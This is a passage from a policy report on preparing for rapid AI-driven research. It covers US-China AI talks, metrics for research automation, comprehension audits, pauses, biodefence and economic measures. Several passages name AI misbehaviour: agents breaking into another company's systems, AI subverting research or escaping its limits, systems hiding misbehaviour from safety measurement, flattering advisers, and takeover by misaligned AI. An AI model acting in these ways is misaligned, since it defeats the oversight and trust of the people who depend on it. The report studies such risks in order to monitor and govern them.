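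A joint project would make violations easiest to identify, but it would be the hardest option for states to agree on. Its precedent is the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in June 1946, when no other country had atomic bombs. Under the plan, an international authority would have owned or managed every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines. Any secret plant run by a country would have broken the rules, so inspectors would not have needed to work out whether it was for electricity or bombs. The United States would have given up its weapons once the controls were working, and no state could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

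An AI version would face the same dispute over who moves first. The leading state would have to hand over its best models before it could be sure that nobody had a secret project, while the others would have to stop work before they could be sure of a share. A joint project would also put all the most capable AI in one institution. If a faction captured it, or its systems turned out to be misaligned, nobody outside would have comparable AI to respond with.

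Sharing the benefits asks less of governments, and they could add it to any of these arrangements. It works by making second place less frightening. In the earlier example from the model by Abraham and colleagues, coming first was worth 10 and coming second was worth 2. With a shared cost of 1, each country gained by accelerating whatever its rival did. Now suppose the two agree that the winner will hand over 3, so that first place is worth 7 and second place 5. A country that accelerates alone has a 75% chance of coming first and can expect

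0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 5 − 1 = 5.5

If both countries hold back, each has an expected payoff of 6. Each now prefers to hold back as long as the other does, even though the technology is as dangerous as before.

The winner of an AI race might break its promise to share the benefits, since it would be strongest just when it had to keep that promise. Governments could reduce that risk by sharing early, for instance by exchanging stakes in AI companies or putting some of their data centres on each other's territory. Sharing income, medicines and supervised access to AI services would spread the gains without releasing model weights that terrorists could steal. But no amount of income would satisfy a government that expects the winner to disarm it, so nuclear powers would also need to agree on military limits.

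### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

The United States and China are far from agreeing to any of these designs. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month, they agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

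Such a channel could help if, for example, an American company's agents broke into Chinese systems, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Washington could quickly tell Beijing that it had not ordered the attack. But the White House gave no start date, and InfoCom, a Greek technology site, noted that nobody had defined which incidents would count or what the two sides would tell each other. Two months later, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* said it was still unclear what the channel would cover or how it would work.

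President Trump has shown little interest in going further. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He put the American lead at a year or more. A leader who thinks this way has little reason to admit inspectors under either MAIM or a treaty.

His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said more on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is a sensible place to start, because rivals can compare tests without revealing how they build their models.

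Six days later, Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. The controls may preserve an American lead, but they complicate any later agreement. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it may still buy while it tries to build its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If China succeeds, inspectors will have to monitor a second supply chain, over which Washington will have less influence.

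Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to always keep people involved in decisions about major military operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes this. The Chinese account says only that AI should stay under human control, without mentioning military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. As Bessent describes it, the pledge goes beyond the one Xi and President Biden made in November 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But it leaves open whether a commander must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole, in which case AI could still choose every target. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump et Xi Jinping s'accordent*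 notes.

The same meeting produced a promise to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The phrase seems to be used here in its broader sense of good relations, including on trade and law enforcement.

United Daily News reported that the governments set the next AI dialogue for 27 November. Their diplomacy earlier that month had produced an unwritten pledge and a plan to compare testing methods, but no announced limits on AI development and no inspections. Writing in Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such duties would protect the public from unsafe products, but they could easily miss the systems that matter most to the balance of power, because a company can use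 a model for AI research for months without releasing it.

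## What can laboratories, governments and societies prepare?

Companies and governments can prepare for much faster AI progress without waiting for Washington and Beijing to agree on limits. Some preparation would be wasted, though. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of searching for new drugs by hand, which will add little if AI is about to make the search much faster. A sceptic could extend this reasoning to every problem except alignment, and conclude that people should align superintelligence first and let it solve the rest.

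### What can wait for better AI?

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that waiting fails if a decision arrives before any AI can help with it, or if the chance to act disappears first. Institutions take years to build, and early rules tend to last. The last major treaty on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and they expect countries to make important new agreements around 2027. Applied to their main challenges, the test gives roughly these answers:

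| Challenge | Can it wait? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI | No | A misaligned superintelligence would not help to solve it |
| Seizure of power by people | No | Weaker AI may be enough to make it possible |
| New biological weapons and drones | No | They may arrive before the defences |
| AI that manipulates public debate | No | It may arrive before AI that can counter it |
| Claims on resources in space | Partly | Countries may soon set lasting precedents, but they could postpone missions to other stars |
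| Rights of digital minds | Partly | Early laws may last, but better research could improve them |
| Machines that build things molecule by molecule | Mostly | They will probably come late |

Societies cannot rely on a later superintelligence to solve **concentration of power**. A coup could happen before superintelligence exists. It needs less capable AI than an AI takeover does, because the plotters already have money, official positions or soldiers. If they succeeded, they would also control any superintelligence developed later, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

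Concentration of power becomes harder to prevent over time. Suppose two equal factions each value power in proportion to its square root. A guaranteed half is then worth 0.71 to each of them, while an even chance of everything is worth 0.5, so both should agree to share. Once one faction has won, sharing would reduce the value of its power from 1 to 0.71 and bring it nothing in return. AI researchers also have limited time to act. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that they could refuse as a bloc to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines, but that threat will be much weaker once AI can do their jobs.

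Governments could spread data centres and chip production across several democracies, and keep advanced AI available to many groups. Developers could decide in advance what a system should do if a president gives an order that may violate the constitution. In their paper on an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues also want governments to consider publishing key information about the AI they use and giving citizens' groups timely access to AI that can detect and contest abuses. These measures can conflict with other aims. Merging all advanced AI development into one project, for instance, would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety but put far more power in one place.

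**New weapons** differ in how urgently they require preparation. A much larger industrial base could build far more nuclear warheads, but the factories would have to be built first. Small drones need less industry. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one deadly, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in a single large aircraft hangar. At ten cubic centimetres each, eight billion would fill a cube about 43 metres on a side. Biological weapons are the most pressing case, because cheaper gene synthesis reduces the skill and money an attacker needs, and a pathogen reproduces after release.

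### Which measurements would give warning?

Much of the evidence that research is speeding up exists only inside AI companies, which use their best systems internally before they release them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for how much AI research is automated, how fast AI improves, and whether people can still oversee the work. It defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap by giving people better monitoring tools, or widen it by producing more work than they can review.

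Several of the metrics are fairly easy for companies to collect:

- the number of researchers and how they spend their time;
- how computing power is divided among different uses;
- the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, instead of people;
- which important decisions AI makes or influences;
- what AI systems have permission to do.

Other metrics are harder to collect. Companies could record attempts by AI to subvert research, or look back at serious defects to see how long each went unnoticed and who had reviewed the work. They should also compare AI's effect on safety research with its effect on capabilities research. Safety research may be harder to speed up because safety is harder to measure, especially if a system hides its misbehaviour. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. More AI use in high-stakes decisions would be much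 more worrying if defects were also rising.

Cunningham and colleagues ask for data that would show whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration. They most want companies to publish how fast algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. To learn whether researchers can make up for scarce chips, a company could randomly vary how many researchers and chips each team gets. An easier method is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

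The spending data could say a good deal about the feedback loop. Recall that s is the extra research effort that comes from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues show that, if companies spend their money efficiently,

s = γ × S

S is the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, and γ (gamma) is the percentage increase in AI workers that one point is worth. Estimates derived from older studies put γ at about 0.15 to 0.3. Under the main assumptions, s has to reach about 0.15 for a self-sustaining acceleration, so running AI researchers would have to take up between half and all of research spending. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, the required share falls to between a quarter and a half. The range is wide because the estimates of γ are weak and out of date, but one published figure would still rule out some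 possibilities.

OpenAI agrees that the public needs to know how AI is driving research inside the companies, as well as about particular incidents and safeguards. But publishing metrics does not commit anyone to act on them. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level of these metrics that would trigger limits.

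### From readings to action

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a clear sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing 50% of the work of machine-learning researchers. Otherwise, each advance may look too small to justify a response. Whether AI has reached 50% depends on what counts as "doing" the work. By Anthropic's count, Claude led only 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, but AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of it.

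Measurement error causes a similar problem. METR, for example, estimated a speed-up of 1.9 at Anthropic, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the trigger were a doubling, this estimate would have met a rule that required part of the interval to lie above 2, but not one that required all of it to. Because a late response could do much more harm than a false alarm, modest measures should start when part of the interval is above the trigger, and drastic ones only when all of it is.

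The proposals could fit together as follows, though no company has adopted such a scheme:

| Reading | Response |
|---|---|
| AI may be doing half of researchers' work | Governments activate emergency plans and demand fuller reports |
| AI makes more high-stakes decisions and defects rise | The company withdraws some permissions and restores human review |
| AI subverts research or escapes its limits | The company isolates the systems and pauses the affected work |
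| Research effort rises by 15% or more per index point | Regulators limit how far capability may rise in a given period |
| A team cannot explain its own work | The team stops until it can |

The last row comes from Bodkin and colleagues. In their "comprehension audits", independent auditors select a piece of research, and the people responsible explain it without help from AI. Somebody on the team must thoroughly understand its design, how it behaves and how the team produced it. The team doesn't have to explain a model's behaviour more deeply than the field as a whole can. If the team fails, it must stop developing that work and hold back any release that depends on it. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company withdraws the affected releases.

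Auditors could examine a random sample of the work instead of all of it. If teams fail to understand 10% of their work, a sample of 30 pieces has a 96% chance of including at least one that they do not understand. Bodkin and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which developers who used AI to learn a programming library understood it less well, without working significantly faster on average. They also quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more.

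This kind of audit tests understanding, so it could miss sabotage that a well-informed team had also missed. It would also become harder to pass as research grew more difficult. If AI began to produce useful work that no person could follow, the company would have to leave that work unused or weaken the rule. Even so, the rule would force an open decision when a company might otherwise not notice that people could no longer follow the work.

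### Slowing down at the dangerous moment

The 22-author paper recommends that policymakers get better information about automated research, develop ways to control its pace, and prepare society to adapt. Possible controls include limits on how much capability may increase within a given period, and conditions companies must meet before continuing. Governments could also work with data centres on ways to pause particular research jobs, and require companies to run some tests on networks with no outside connection.

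Outside inspectors would make such rules easier to enforce. Chan and colleagues propose stationing them at some AI companies, as the American nuclear regulator does at power plants. Their proposal would apply the strictest duties only to companies at the frontier of automated research or above a capability threshold. Current reporting laws either cover internal use poorly or do not specify which indicators companies must report.

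Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators and that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. METR's eleven-week investigation at Anthropic that autumn shows what such access can reveal, but also that it has limits, because outsiders could not see the most informative evidence.

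Bodkin and colleagues report that Amodei's proposal also includes checkpoints based on capability, while Eli Lifland and colleagues suggest capping the computing power for capabilities research and making companies wait before they use a new model for AI research. The waiting period would act directly on the feedback loop by setting a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. If every model had to wait three months before helping to build its successor, there could be at most four generations in a year, however capable the models were.

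The effect of a cap on computing power depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. In the earlier weak-link calculation, even unlimited thinking only doubled effective research effort, and a cap would keep that limit in place. If AI can learn almost as much from small experiments as from large ones, the cap will constrain research much less.

Another possible condition is a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies could be required to present one before training begins, because a model can do damage before its release. Several recent incidents involved models that were not yet public. The safety case would have to state what the developer expects the model to be able to do, how it will contain the model, and which results would stop the training. But a developer cannot test a model that does not exist yet, so it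 would need to update the case during training. Bodkin and colleagues say that nobody has yet demonstrated a safety case for using powerful, possibly misaligned AI under strict controls.

#### The case against slowing down

If faster AI would bring treatments that save a million lives a year, delaying it by six months would lead to 500,000 deaths. In a world of eight billion people, the delay would save more lives than were lost if it cut the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than about one in 16,000. That is a small reduction, but a pause reduces the danger only if someone uses the time to make AI safer. If developers merely waited, the same 500,000 people would die and the risk of catastrophe would not fall.

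Rivals may also continue development while one company pauses. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that openly available models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If a company paused alone for longer than that, anyone could potentially download a system as capable as its own, without the safety work. Its closest competitors would catch up sooner. National rules avoid part of this problem, but rules that bind other countries need the verification methods discussed earlier.

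Enforcement is weak when the company that promises to slow down also decides whether it has kept the promise. But under stronger enforcement, Chan and colleagues warn, a government could use badly designed rules to slow every company except one it favours. Such favouritism would be harder if the criteria were published, the same limits applied to every developer above the threshold, and courts could review decisions.

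MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider the reverse approach of speeding up AI research now. If developers found more of the available improvements early, fewer would remain when AI took over the research, and the most rapid phase might be less extreme. This approach is risky because it would also bring that phase on sooner, when alignment research and public institutions would be less prepared.

### Defences that arrive first

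Societies do not need to slow all technology development if they can build the right defences before the dangerous technology arrives. This is easier in some fields than in others. Chan and colleagues think defence may lag in biology because AI can speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient.

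Physical protection is therefore worth putting in place before anyone knows what the threat will be. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend protective equipment, systems that detect and track new pathogens, and far-UVC light, a kind of ultraviolet light that can disinfect indoor air. These measures can help even if none works perfectly. Suppose each infected person would normally infect 2.5 others. If masks prevent 40% of infections and cleaner air prevents 40% of the rest, each person infects only 0.9 others and the outbreak shrinks, whereas with either measure alone it would keep growing. Installing lights and stockpiling equipment takes years, so AI could not supply this defence at short notice.

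In software, attack and defence are both digital work, and AI can speed up both. But writing repairs faster helps little unless owners also install them faster. Suppose that half of the machines still at risk receive a repair each week, so that only 6% remain exposed after four weeks. Attackers can study a published repair to find the flaw it fixes. If AI cuts the time they need from four weeks to one day, about 91% of the machines will still be exposed when they strike, instead of 6%.

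AI companies could give the maintainers of widely used software access to new models before the public. Because open models are about four months behind the newest ones, this would give defenders a useful head start against most criminals. It would not help against a state that had stolen the newest model, or protect machines whose owners never update them. Hospitals and water companies may therefore benefit more from automatic updates and spare equipment than from another tool for finding flaws.

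#### Governments that can decide in time

If technology advanced ten times faster than today, it would make 15 years' worth of progress while a legislature spent 18 months on a law. Chan and colleagues recommend writing emergency plans for mass unemployment, international crises and loss of control over AI. Governments could rehearse these plans, as armed forces do, and decide in advance who has the authority to act.

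Officials will also need AI to understand what is happening. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that British and American civil servants working on sensitive matters could not easily use the best models available to the public. Governments can change their purchasing rules, arrange secure access and train staff before a crisis. Access will not guarantee good decisions, since leaders already ignore impartial experts and choose advisers for their loyalty. An AI system that flatters its user would make this worse.

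Faster decisions can also weaken checks on power. If AI helps a president draft a hundred orders a day, courts and legislatures need comparable help to examine them. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest buying AI tools to strengthen the checks between branches of government. Emergency powers should also expire unless the legislature renews them.

### If wages no longer spread the gains

Faster growth would not automatically protect people who live on their wages, as the discussion of labour's share showed, but it could make them easier to compensate. Suppose output starts at 100 and workers receive 60. In a slow case, output rises to 120 and labour's share falls to 45%, so wages fall to 54. In a fast case, output rises to 1,000 but labour's share falls to 1%, so wages fall to 10.

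Workers lose far more in the fast case, but restoring their income to 60 takes only 5% of the income from capital, compared with 9% in the slow case. The greater danger in the fast case is that wages collapse before a government can collect and distribute the money.

**Taxes on capital** can raise that money without the government buying anything first, and revenue rises with profits. But owners may move their capital abroad, and taxes can slow growth when investors would have spent the money on more machines. In the earlier example of machines that build machines, owners reinvested 60% of their income and the stock of machines grew by 30% a year. A 20% tax cuts that growth to 24% if owners reinvest the same share of what is left and the government spends the revenue. After a decade, the economy is 8.6 times its original size instead of 13.8 times. A tax on land avoids both problems because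 nobody can move land or make less of it in response.

**Public ownership stakes** give the government a share of profits without relying on a new tax each year. A public fund can reinvest its dividends, so it need not slow growth. A country with no large AI companies may be unable to tax foreign companies' profits, but it can buy their shares, as Norway does with its oil wealth. But the fund has to buy before share prices reflect the expected boom, and it loses money if the boom never comes. A government that owns part of an AI company also profits when regulators treat that company leniently. Non-voting shares would limit political control of the company but would not remove this conflict of interest.

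**Income support** spends money rather than raising it, so one of the other two options has to fund it. Temporary payments and retraining suit a slow change in which most people can find other work. If machines could do nearly every job, retraining would not lead to work, and people would need a permanent income. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that adjustment costs may rise with the speed of change, which is a reason to set up the payment system early, even if payments start at zero.

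These policies also distribute power differently. People who depend entirely on a government payment have little protection if a small group captures the government. Giving each citizen shares directly would make their income harder to take away, though some people would sell their shares unless the law prevented it. A sensible combination would be a modest, widely owned stake bought early, a tax that rises if labour's share of income falls, and a payment system that can reach everyone quickly.

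### What is worth doing at any speed?

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that much preparation costs little if the explosion never comes and is extremely valuable if it does. That is true of some of these measures but not all:

| Measure | If AI advances slowly | If AI advances very fast |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting on automated research | Corrects exaggerated claims cheaply | Gives warning, if a response is ready |
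| Outside evaluators in companies | Find ordinary safety and security failures | Help only if they can report or stop work quickly |
| Comprehension audits | Keep staff skilled, at some cost in speed | May halt work that people can no longer follow |
| Computing caps and waiting periods | Delay benefits for little gain | Slow the feedback loop itself |
| Cleaner air, masks and disease tracking | Reduce ordinary infections too | Protect against pathogens nobody has seen |
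| Better software maintenance | Prevents ordinary crime | Helps if installation keeps pace |
| Emergency plans and AI for officials | Improve everyday government | May be the only way to respond in time |
| Public stakes and payment systems | Modest return, with some financial risk | Spread gains that wages no longer spread |

The case for acting now is strongest for reporting, disease defences, software maintenance and emergency planning, because these are useful even if forecasts about AI are wrong. Caps and waiting periods could be very valuable during an intelligence explosion but needlessly costly without one, so governments could write them into law now and leave them inactive until agreed measurements crossed a threshold. Legislators could then debate the limits, appeals process and expiry date before any acceleration began, since they might not have time afterwards.
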